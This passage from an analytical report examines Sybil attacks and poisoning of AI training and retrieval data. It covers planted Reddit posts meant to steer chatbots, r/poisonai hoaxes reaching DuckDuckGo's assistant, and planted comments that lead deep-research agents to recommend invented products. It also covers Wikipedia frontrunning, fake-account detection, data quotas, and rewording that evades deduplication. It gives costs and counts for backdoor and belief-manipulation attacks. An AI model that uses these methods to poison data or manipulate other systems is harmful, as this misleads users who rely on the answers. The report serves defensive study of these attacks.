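There is better evidence of a wider trade in such posts. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that want ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. PPC Land reports that one firm advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". The advertisement shows intent, but not how many accounts the agents use or whether they pose as customers. Reddit says it removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's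 *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Fake accounts are therefore probably common on the site, but most may have nothing to do with AI.

Public data rarely shows who is behind a recommendation. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six knife forums. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the figure was 31%, compared with 8%.

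These accounts were about 4.5 years old and had posted in about 66 communities, similar to accounts in a comparison group. They may belong to enthusiasts, but bought or hijacked accounts could look the same.

### The r/poisonai community

Members of r/poisonai, another Reddit community, openly post falsehoods, hoping AI models will repeat them. One post claimed that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. The community started in January 2026 and soon had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

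In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave an AI-written answer stating that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces this partly to r/poisonai, where Vance's death from rabies was a running joke. The search assistant probably retrieved the claim from the web rather than learning it in training. Its answer cited a fake news article (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1644*), and it gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, which was too recent for training to explain the error by the time Dellinger's article appeared on 25 June. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said its search assistant had been "deliberately tricked".

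This case shows intent, planted text and a changed answer, but again no fake accounts. Some members may run several accounts, but a community of this size hardly needs fake ones, and people who coordinate openly are not carrying out a Sybil attack. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the community r/poison, quotes a Reddit spokesperson as saying the site had taken no action against it because it is "clearly satire". Software that processes the posts one at a time may not recognize them as satire.

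### How often does a planted comment reach the answer?

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested how planted comments affect deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling subscriptions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same few pages often came up for different questions on a topic.

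The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. The attack succeeded if the final report named the invention:

P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named, if retrieved)

| Agent | Planted text retrieved | Invention named, if retrieved | Invention named, all reports |
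|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38% to 51% range in the abstract comes from the middle column, but the last column better describes the risk to someone who asks a question. Results also varied widely by subject. STORM named an invented roadside assistance company every time it retrieved the planted text, but never named an invented cryptocurrency investment.

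In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with a longer planted passage. The passage accounted for less than 4% of the text they retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the invention. A third test used 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Zhang and colleagues did not test commercial agents, because that would have required posting false text on the live web. They instead counted the agents' citations and found that 12% of Gemini Deep Research's came from user-written sites, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The risk may therefore vary widely between products. The study also did not test whether moderators would remove the comments before an agent found them.

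One defence, blocking eight user-written sites, lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue, perhaps rightly, that their scoring undervalues first-hand experience, which would mean it understates the loss.

The basic attack needs only one comment from one account, so it is not a Sybil attack. Changing a trained model may take thousands of comments, so fake accounts are far more useful for attacking training data than for attacking retrieval. Extra accounts could still help a retrieval attack. Planting text on three pages raised the success rate to between 33% and 46%, and the researchers note that automated upvotes could move a comment to the top of a thread, where an agent is more likely to read it.

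### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which DFRLab looked for in Common Crawl, publishes pro-Kremlin content on websites it controls. Many sites repeating one message can look like independent sources, much as fake accounts look like independent people. But social media moderators cannot remove these sites, and account limits do not affect them.

DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to shape chatbots' answers. It cites investigations by several groups, including the American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard, which found Russian propaganda in chatbots' web results. These findings concern what chatbots retrieve when answering, not their training data.

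There is less evidence about training. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024, a year before the count reached 40,000. DFRLab predicts that this material will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because most of the articles are newer than Llama 3.1's training data.

This prediction may be too strong. If FineWeb's filters kept these articles at the 8.7% rate measured for ordinary web pages, about 3,500 would remain, or perhaps more because they are in English. That is well above the 250 documents needed for a simple backdoor, but the articles have no trigger and cover many subjects, so few may support any one claim. Archived pages may also have no detectable effect on a model, as with Reliable Russian News and Llama 3.1. The prediction is more plausible for subjects that few other sources cover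 and for languages with little text online.

### Can an extra account protect someone's face?

A person can also use a second account to protect their privacy. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a defence against companies that collect social media photos to train facial recognition models. The tool, also called Fawkes, makes tiny changes to a person's photos before the person posts them. A model trained on these photos learns the wrong features for that person and fails to recognise them in an unaltered photo.

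The protection weakens when unaltered photos get out, for example when a friend posts some. In one experiment, the model recognised the person more than 61% of the time once more than 15% of the photos of them in its training data were unaltered.

The second account addresses this by posting pictures of somebody else, or of a computer-generated face. The tool changes each picture so that a recognition model finds it similar to the first person's real face. It looks for the change δ that minimises

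Dist(Φ(x), Φ(c + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here *x* is an unaltered photo of the person and *c* is a picture for the second account. Φ is the set of features the model extracts, Dist measures how far apart two sets of features are, and ρ keeps the change too small to notice. The model then learns similar features under two names and becomes less likely to give the person's real name.

With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the person's photos were unaltered. This is a small Sybil attack because it works only if the company counts the two accounts as different people. Shan and colleagues simulated the account with a name from an existing dataset and assumed the person knew which feature extractor the company used. When they designed the pictures to work against four possible extractors, average protection stayed above 65%.

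Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a way around Fawkes in *Oriole*. A company takes some unaltered photos of a person, makes many altered versions of each with the technique Fawkes uses, and trains its model on those. It then alters every new photo before trying to recognise it. In the most successful test, this raised the recognition rate for people protected by Fawkes from 12.0% to 87.5%. In three other tests, the rate reached between 71% and 76%.

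Chen and colleagues argue that extra accounts, however many, would not stop this, because the altered photos have different features from both the real face and the second account's pictures. They did not test this claim. Their method also needs leaked photos and worked much less well when it had only a few, so a second account might still help someone who has kept most unaltered photos private.

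### Has any planted text changed a production model?

The table sorts the real-world cases by what the evidence shows.

| Case | Planted text | Changed answers through retrieval | Changed a trained model | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide marketing on r/biohackers | Alleged | Not shown | Not shown | Alleged |
| Brand mentions in knife forums | Possible | Not shown | Not shown | Possible |
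| r/poisonai and DuckDuckGo | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Possible |
| Hot dog article | Shown | Shown | Not shown | None |
| Pravda network | Shown | Shown | Not yet testable | Relies on websites |
| RT article in Llama 3.1 | Shown | Not tested | Model memorised the text | Published on RT's own site |

None of these cases shows that fake accounts changed a trained production model. The RT article, which promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, is the best evidence that a model learned from propaganda. But RT published it under its own name, and a model that can recite an article will not necessarily repeat its claims to a user.

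A real case would be hard to prove. An investigator would first have to link the accounts to one party, which usually takes device and connection records that only the platform holds. The investigator would then have to show that the accounts' posts entered the training set, but large developers do not publish their full training data. OpenAI's public summary, for instance, describes types of sources but not individual posts.

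Showing that the posts changed the model would be harder still. If a chatbot starts recommending one brand more often, the cause could be covert marketing, a better product, more praise from real fans or a change in post-training. The surest test is to train a second model without the suspicious posts and compare the two, which is very expensive for a large model. DFRLab's method of looking for memorised text would probably miss a campaign whose comments are all worded differently, and it does not work on post-trained chatbots.

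The people most likely to know about such a case may also keep quiet. A marketing agency has no reason to reveal a method that works, and a developer may prefer to fix its model without telling customers that someone manipulated it.

Planted text can go unnoticed for years even where anyone can inspect it. Zhang and colleagues recall that one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and that nobody discovered them for more than a decade, until 2022. Models trained on Chinese Wikipedia during those years probably learned from the hoaxes, although the hoaxes were not aimed at AI.

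## How much does moderation remove, and is it soon enough?

The cost example above assumed that each fake account makes 20 posts before the platform removes it. Cutting that to five would quadruple the attacker's costs, but platforms don't seem to publish the real number. They do publish how many accounts and posts they remove, and the totals are very large. The number of fake accounts that survive and the time a planted post stays online are much harder to find. A crawler can copy a post only while it is online, so removing it slowly may not keep it out of the training data.

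### How do platforms find fake accounts?

Platforms combine several kinds of evidence, which become available at different points in an account's life.

| Evidence | What the platform examines | When it can act | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up signals | Phone number, device, internet address, bursts of registrations | Before the first post | Hijacked accounts, and accounts registered slowly from separate devices |
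| Links between accounts | Friendships and follows | Once the account has connections | Fake accounts with many real friends |
| Shared behaviour and timing | Whether accounts do the same things at the same moments | After some activity | Dormant accounts |
| Content classifiers | Wording, web links, repeated claims | When a post appears | Ordinary-looking opinions, each worded differently |
| User reports | Complaints from readers | After people have seen the post | Convincing posts, and posts that few people read |

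Checks during or just after sign-up catch the most fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) reports that Facebook disabled more than 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them during registration or within minutes of it. Reddit also checks accounts as people create them and, according to Bloomberg, uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour that its older systems missed.

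The last form of moderation is user reports. They work badly for comments under old blog posts, which crawlers may copy long after people have stopped reading them. An attacker can also use fake accounts to report honest people, and if a platform removes posts automatically after a few complaints, those people's posts will be taken down.

### Spreading trust from known real users

Many detection methods use the network of friendships. They assume that real people seldom befriend fake accounts, so that only a few links join the two groups. Trust that starts with known real users should then reach other real users quickly and fake accounts slowly. A typical version has four steps:

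1. The platform picks some accounts that it knows belong to real people and gives each the same amount of trust.
2. Every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The platform repeats this a few times.
3. The platform divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because popular accounts collect more.
4. Staff investigate the accounts with the lowest scores.

Suppose a network has 1,000 real users and 100 fake accounts, each with 20 friends, and only 20 friendships connect the two groups. Fake accounts then make up 20 of the 20,000 entries on real users' friend lists, so once trust has spread evenly among the real users, about 0.1% of it crosses to the fake accounts in each round. After ten more rounds, the fake accounts hold about 1% of all trust, although they make up 9% of the accounts. Their average score is about a tenth of a real user's, which puts them at the bottom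 of the ranking. The platform has to stop the process early, because trust would eventually spread evenly across the whole network.

Now suppose each fake account befriends ten real users and no other fake accounts. The number of links between the two groups rises from 20 to 1,000, and about 5% of the real users' trust passes to the fake accounts in each round. After the correction for number of friends, the fake accounts score the same as the real ones.

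### What the fake accounts on Renren did

Fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users, behaved much more like the second example. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied about 650,000 of them with Renren's help in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014). More than 70% had no links to any other fake account. They sent friend requests to popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers.

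Most of the fake accounts that did have fake friends belonged to one large connected group. The dates of the friendships suggested that the group had formed by accident. The software that attackers used to find popular users had sometimes picked other fake accounts. The group was too loosely connected for existing methods to detect, even though it looked like the kind of cluster that a trust-spreading method should find.

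Behaviour was a more reliable sign of a fake account. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 real ones that volunteers had checked by hand. On average, recipients accepted 26% of friend requests from the fake accounts and 79% of those from real users. A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fake accounts and none of the real ones. Using a detector based on such signals, Renren banned more than 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011.

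Yang and colleagues found that many fake accounts worked together to promote the same spam blogs, even with no friendships between them. They could connect these accounts by comparing what they shared and when. This kind of evidence is well suited to detecting attacks on training data, because an attacker who wants a model to learn one claim has to repeat it from many accounts. Random delays and varied wording would weaken the evidence.

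The Renren detector could not classify inactive accounts, so it could not catch fake accounts while attackers left them idle. Renren had separate checks for crude bulk registration, such as many new accounts from one internet address.

### Judging a new account by its friend requests

Trust-spreading methods also need time, because a new account has too few friends to place it in the network. Breuer and colleagues note that tests of these methods often left out accounts younger than some cutoff, which ranged from one to six months. Their algorithm, SybilEdge, classifies Facebook accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests.

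SybilEdge uses two differences between real and fake accounts. Fake accounts send requests to different people, and some of those people respond differently to fake accounts than to real ones. The algorithm learns both patterns from older accounts that Facebook has already classified. It starts with a general estimate of how common fake accounts are and updates it with each request:

odds of being fake = starting odds × (chance that a fake account picks these people / chance that a real user does) × (chance that they respond this way to a fake account / chance that they respond this way to a real user)

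For example, suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, which gives starting odds of 1 to 19. A new account sends requests to three people, and a fake account is twice as likely as a real user to pick each of them. The odds rise eightfold to 8 to 19, or a 30% chance that the account is fake. Two of the three then decline. Both are three times as likely to decline a request from a fake account as one from a real user, so the odds rise ninefold to 72 to 19, or a 79% chance. The full algorithm also gives less weight to people about whom Facebook has little data.

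In tests on Facebook's network, SybilEdge gave a randomly chosen fake account a higher score than a randomly chosen real one more than 90% of the time. It does not assume that fake accounts befriend each other, so the Renren pattern would not defeat it. But it needs friend requests, and an account on Reddit or a typical forum can comment for years without sending one. A forum could try a similar calculation using the threads an account joins and the replies it gets, though Breuer and colleagues did not test this.

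### Why an accurate detector flags so many real people

Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fake accounts but wrongly flags 1% of real ones. The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones, so just over half of the flagged accounts belong to real people.

| Fake accounts | Real users wrongly flagged | Fake accounts caught | Real people flagged | Flags that are correct |
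|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the total | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% of the total | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 5% of the total | 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

The platform could ask staff to check every flagged account before banning it. At two minutes each, checking the 19,400 accounts in the first row would take about 650 hours. The platform could also ban only accounts that a second detector, using a different kind of evidence, flags too. If that detector were equally good and made its mistakes independently, both would flag only 99 real people, along with about 9,000 fake accounts. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a real person who has just joined and posts a lot may look suspicious to both detectors.

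A small test can also miss a serious error rate. The Renren limit of 40 requests an hour flagged none of 1,000 real users, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the limit would wrongly flag 660,000 of 220 million users, slightly more than all the fake accounts in the study.

### What do platforms say they remove?

On 6 July 2026, Reddit said that its improved automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day, along with the nearly 2 million fake votes mentioned earlier. Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Bloomberg compares this with the same period a year earlier, but Engadget compares it with the previous three months.

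The 25,000 items are a small part of what disappears from the site. Reddit counted about 154 million posts and comments that moderators or staff removed, or that users deleted themselves, in the second half of 2025, which was about 7% of the 2.2 billion posted. Spam accounted for 54% of the removals by staff. These figures don't measure how much planted text Reddit missed.

Facebook's figures are larger still. Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it acts against and an estimate of how many remain among active users. The table combines Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 with the second-half figures from its *Report March 2026* (2026).

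| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts actioned | Estimated share of active users that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Between the first and second quarters, removals fell by about a third while the estimated share of fake accounts rose. Between the third and fourth, both rose. Meta switched from counting monthly users to counting daily users halfway through the year, so the 3% and the 5% are not directly comparable. Even so, the number of removals clearly does not predict how many fake accounts remain.

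Facebook's removal total is a poor measure of its defences, partly because it includes failed attempts to register. If an attacker's software tries to register 1,000 accounts and Facebook blocks 990, the total rises by 990 and the attacker still has ten accounts. If Facebook then makes registration harder and the attacker gives up after 100 attempts, the total falls even though the defence has improved. A high count can mean strict enforcement, a large problem or both, as PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* points out.

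Meta's figure for the share of fake accounts it finds by itself has a similar weakness. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that its systems had detected 99.9% of the fake accounts in the fourth quarter before any user reported them, but this is a percentage of the accounts Meta acted against, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed. The equivalent figure for early 2019 was 99.8%, yet Breuer and colleagues say fake accounts made up roughly 5% of monthly active users that year, which would be about 120 million of an average 2.43 billion.

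The accounts in a Sybil attack on training data would probably look different from most of the accounts in these totals. Meta told the same committee that it disrupted six covert influence networks in the first half of 2026, which together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts. The attacker in the cost example needed 500 accounts, and a platform could miss a group of that size even if it removed a billion crude fakes each quarter.

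### Is the post still online when the crawler arrives?

A planted post can do its work in the time between publication and removal. If a crawler visits a page once every *M* days at a random moment, and moderators remove the post after *L* days, the chance that the crawler copies it is

P(copied) = L/M, up to a maximum of 1

For a page that a crawler visits every 30 days, this gives:

| Time until removal | Chance that the crawler copies the post |
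|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.01% |
| 6 hours | 0.8% |
| 3 days | 10% |
| 2 weeks | 47% |
| 30 days or more | 100% |

The earlier estimate of 6,300 blog comments for a simple backdoor assumed that every comment stayed up until the crawler collected it. The attacker would need 63,000 comments if moderators removed every comment after three days, and about 760,000 if they removed every comment after six hours.

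No moderation team catches everything, though, and the posts it misses soon matter more than its speed. If moderators never find a fraction *m* of the planted posts, the chance becomes

P(copied) = m + (1 − m) × L/M

If the platform misses 20% of the attacker's comments and removes the rest after three days, the chance is 28% and the attacker needs about 22,500 comments. Removing the rest after six hours lowers the chance only to 21% and raises the number needed to about 30,500. At that point, the platform would gain more by finding half of the comments it misses than by removing comments faster.

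Developers often combine several crawls, which gives crawlers more chances to copy a post before moderators remove it. A developer could limit this by keeping only the newest copy of each page, which would omit comments that moderators had removed by then. It would still include recent planted comments that moderators had not yet found.

### Wikipedia edits made just before a snapshot

The formula assumes that the attacker does not know when the copying will happen. That assumption can fail for Wikipedia, whose snapshot schedule is public. Wikipedia discourages crawlers and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which for the English version start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. An edit made at a random time and reverted after five minutes has roughly one chance in 4,000 of entering a snapshot.

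Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker could get malicious edits into a Wikipedia snapshot by predicting when each article would be copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict the time to the minute. An edit made just before then would enter the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it straight afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning, and conservatively estimated that an attacker could use it to change 6.5% of English Wikipedia. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

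The damage would depend on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection. In the modern collection mentioned earlier, it makes up 0.067% of the documents. But developers may give such a trusted source extra weight, and an attacker who cares about one subject needs to change only a few articles.

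Carlini and colleagues propose two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order. Copying them all takes nearly a day, so an edit that lasts five minutes would have about one chance in 290 of being included, even if the attacker knew the date. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold back each edit for a while and leave it out if a trusted moderator reverts it.

Waiting is probably the better defence, because it stops every edit that volunteers catch within the waiting period. It makes the data slightly older, but that hardly matters for pretraining sets that go back more than a decade. A crawler or a licensed platform could apply the same rule to comments. But the rule only works if somebody notices the planted text in time. It would not have stopped the invented articles on Chinese Wikipedia, which lasted for more than ten years.

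The researchers told Wikipedia and the maintainers of the ten datasets in their study about the problem. Six of the maintainers adopted the fingerprint checks described earlier, but these checks would not catch a bad edit inside a snapshot.

### Do later deletions reach training data?

After a platform deletes a post, a copy may remain in a crawl archive, and developers may have already copied it from there into their training sets. Carlini and colleagues describe this for Wikipedia, where a snapshot taken before an edit is reverted keeps that edit permanently. Anyone who later downloads the snapshot gets the planted text, even if the live article was corrected the same day.

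There seems to be no published measurement of how often AI developers delete posts from their datasets after a platform removes them. Doing so would be difficult for scraped text, because nobody tells the developer about the removal. The developer could revisit the page, but a missing comment might mean that moderators removed it, its author deleted it or the website changed its design.

A platform that licenses its data can send the developer a list of removed posts and the reason for each removal. The list matters most when the developer receives posts as people write them, because even a post removed after five minutes has already been copied. It also lets the developer act on discoveries made months later. If Reddit identifies 500 fake accounts in December, the developer can delete everything those accounts have posted since January before training the next model.

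Deletion from the dataset protects only later models, and only if developers rebuild their training sets instead of reusing old ones.

### Volunteers do much of the work

Reddit says that community moderators, mostly volunteers, made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. If that share applies to all 154 million items, they removed about 80 million in six months, or more than 430,000 a day. The total would be lower if Reddit left users' own deletions out of that share. Software made some of these removals, and the published numbers do not separate them from removals of posts that a moderator read.

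Covert marketing, as in the r/biohackers case, takes more effort to find than ordinary spam. Moderators say catching it depends less and less on automated systems, according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*. In April 2026, Reddit announced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*), but covert marketers have no reason to use it.

An attacker can avoid other moderators by starting a new Reddit community, because the person who starts a community moderates it. The removal of planted posts there then depends on Reddit's own staff and software. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that creating new Reddit communities had worked for some customers in niche industries. A developer could reduce this risk by giving less weight to new communities with few independent members.

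Ahmed also said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit later removed some of them. She keeps publishing so that new posts replace the ones Reddit takes down, though this raises her costs.

### The harm of wrongful removal

Stricter moderation also removes more accounts and posts from honest users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision normally means the share of removals that were correct, so roughly one in eleven Facebook removals was probably a mistake. These figures cover content in general, and Meta does not appear to publish one for fake accounts.

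Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is much more reassuring, reporting that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. Both figures can be correct, because most content never faces removal. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion would be 100 million mistakes. A software bug also briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

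Losing an account is worse than losing a post, because the owner may also lose years of photos, contacts and messages. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts. Some people have good reasons for a second account, such as keeping their work separate from their private life or discussing an illness under another name. Yang and colleagues excluded such accounts from their definition of a Sybil, but a detector that looks for shared devices might still flag them.

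Wrongful removals can distort training data too. If a detector wrongly flags newcomers, people who share a phone or people who write in a second language more often than other users, models trained on the remaining posts will learn less from these groups. The effect could be largest in small languages, where a few hundred wrongly banned accounts might have written much of the available text.

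## How far do data quotas limit the damage?

Some fake accounts will survive moderation, and a data quota limits how much each of them can contribute. If an attacker holds *k* fake accounts and the quota is *q* items per account, the attacker can plant at most *kq* items. (Earlier formulas used *k* for the number of posts per account.) If the attacker uses the whole quota, the planted share of the dataset is

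planted share = kq / (kq + H)

where *H* is the number of honest items that remain under the same quota. The quota has to apply to everyone, because the developer does not know which accounts are fake.

### Does a cap reduce the share or the count?

Suppose 10,000 honest people have written 500,000 posts on a forum, and an attacker has added 1,000 posts from each of 100 fake accounts. The attacker's 100,000 posts make up 16.7% of the total. If the developer keeps at most 20 posts per account, 2,000 of the attacker's posts remain alongside, say, 150,000 honest ones, and the attacker's share falls to 1.3%.

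To get back to 16.7%, the attacker would need 30,000 planted items, which takes 1,500 accounts. At the earlier price of $1.29 per account, the extra 1,400 accounts would cost about $1,800. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor, whatever their share of the training data. If that holds here, the attacker needs only 13 accounts, or more if curation removes some of the documents.

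| Cap per account | Planted items from 100 accounts | Honest items left | Planted share | Accounts needed for a 16.7% share | Accounts needed for 250 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500,000 | 16.7% | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 150,000 | 1.3% | 1,500 | 13 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 250 |

Tightening the cap from 20 items to one removes another 140,000 honest items but barely changes the planted share. With one item per account, the planted share equals the fraction of accounts that are fake, here 100 out of 10,100, and no cap can lower it further. The one-item cap makes a 250-document backdoor harder, but it removes 98% of the honest data.

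Quotas work best against attackers who need a large share of the data, for example to lower a model's general quality or outvote honest labellers. They also stop anyone who has only one or two accounts. They do little against a simple backdoor. Belief manipulation falls in between. The smallest amount of planted text that Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model equalled about 10,000 short comments, which would take 500 accounts at 20 comments each.

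The cap should also limit how much text each account can contribute. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, so 13 accounts could supply them only if the cap did not limit length. If each account could contribute at most 1,000 tokens, about the length of 20 short comments, supplying the same text would take about 420 accounts.

The cap is also a stronger defence if the developer applies it before filtering. Suppose the filters pass 5.5% of planted items, the rate Graf and colleagues measured for pages with planted comments. The attacker then needs about 4,550 items to get 250 through. If the developer first caps each account at 20 items, that takes 228 accounts. If the developer filters first and then keeps up to 20 surviving items per account, 13 accounts are enough again, as long as each posts about 360 items. However, capping first uses up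 part of some honest people's quotas on posts that the filters then discard.

### Kinds of quota

Platforms and developers can limit different things, and each limit has its own weakness.

| Quota | What it limits | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rate limit | Posts per account in a given period | Waits, or adds accounts |
| Cap per account in a dataset | Items from one account | Adds accounts |
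| Cap per domain in a dataset | Items from one website | Spreads comments over many websites |
| Deduplication | Copies of the same text | Rewords each copy |
| User-level differential privacy | One account's effect on the model | Adds accounts |

A daily rate limit renews an account's quota every day, so a patient attacker can still accumulate many posts. With a limit of 20 posts a day, one account can write 250 posts in 13 days and 7,300 in a year. Such a limit may be enough to slow down spam or a rigged vote, but pretraining data can cover more than a decade. A developer who wants to limit an account's total contribution has to count its posts over the whole period.

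A cap on the amount of training data taken from each domain can limit an attacker who publishes through a few websites. It doesn't stop an attacker who posts one comment on each of 6,300 blogs, because each blog stays far below its cap. It also works poorly for large platforms such as Reddit, a single domain with millions of writers, where a cap low enough to restrain one attacker would discard nearly everything honest users wrote.

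### Caps in real datasets

The clearest documented caps come from research on privacy, where developers limit each person's contribution so that the model reveals less about them. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) tested caps on two datasets. One contained 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other, CC-News, contained 708,241 examples of news text from 8,759 web domains. The researchers treated each domain as a user, so the cap applied to each source.

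In one of the two training methods tested, caps of about 128 examples per Stack Overflow user and 16 per CC-News domain worked well. Both caps were close to the median number of examples per user or domain. But a few prolific contributors supply much of the data, so even a cap at the median discards a lot of it. With a cap of 128, all Stack Overflow users together could supply at most 43.8 million examples, so the cap removes at least two-thirds of the dataset. The CC-News cap removes at least 80%.

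These caps may be stricter than a defence against fake accounts needs, because private training adds noise and a higher cap requires more of it. Even so, a cap of 128 examples per account would still let an attacker supply 250 examples from two accounts, although each example in these experiments was at most 128 tokens long.

No large pretraining collection seems to have a documented per-account cap. Developers would struggle to apply one to most scraped text, since curation generally does not separate users' comments from the rest of the page. AI companies also do not appear to publish how many of one user's ratings they train on. Chatbot Arena has a documented limit on how fast people can vote, but it applies to a leaderboard.

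### When a text has several authors

A cap per person is harder to apply when one text includes many people's writing, such as a discussion thread with comments from 50 people. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, studied how to choose texts so that no person appears in more than a fixed number of them. A simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a version that can run on many computers at once and is designed to keep as much data as possible.

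This kind of cap could give an attacker a way to delete honest text. Suppose one fake account comments in 1,000 threads and the cap is 20 threads per account. If the developer treats each thread as a single item, they must drop at least 980 threads, including everything honest people wrote in them. A developer who only wants to limit fake accounts can avoid this by removing only the extra comments. That is harder when the aim is privacy, because other people's replies may quote or describe the person whose comment the developer removed.

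### Deduplication as a cap on repeated text

If a developer keeps one copy of each text, an attacker who posts the same comment from 1,000 accounts gets only one comment into the dataset. The cap per domain is the only other quota in the table that an attacker can't get around by adding accounts. But removing duplicates works only if the software recognises them.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how well rewording defeats filtering. They had a language model write groups of six passages of about 100 words each, all supporting the same wrong answer to a question. In some groups the passages were near-copies, and in others the wording varied. The passages were meant for a chatbot to retrieve, but a developer could run the same filters on training data.

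The first filter compared wording. It divided the number of words two passages shared by the number that appeared in either, and flagged pairs that scored at least 0.6. This caught all the groups of near-copies and none of the reworded ones, whose average score was 0.27. The second filter compared meaning, using a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers. It caught all the near-copies at every setting, but its results on reworded text depended on the threshold.

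| Similarity needed for a match | Reworded groups caught | Genuine pairs on the same topic wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting's 1.8% error rate is high for a developer who compares every post with every other. A thousand honest posts on one topic form 499,500 pairs. If the filter wrongly matched 1.8% of them, each post would match 18 others on average, and deduplication could remove most of the discussion.

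Removing similar opinions would also take away the honest majority's advantage. Suppose 5,000 real people recommend Renault and 50 fake accounts recommend Citroën. If the developer keeps at most 50 posts that make the same point, the dataset ends up with 50 of each. Deduplication is therefore better suited to copied spam than to opinions that many people share.

Varied wording may also make planted text more convincing. Lee and Kim gave a 72-billion-parameter model six planted passages and four genuine ones. It gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. The model received the passages as input, so the effect in training may differ.

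### Quotas for anonymous contributors

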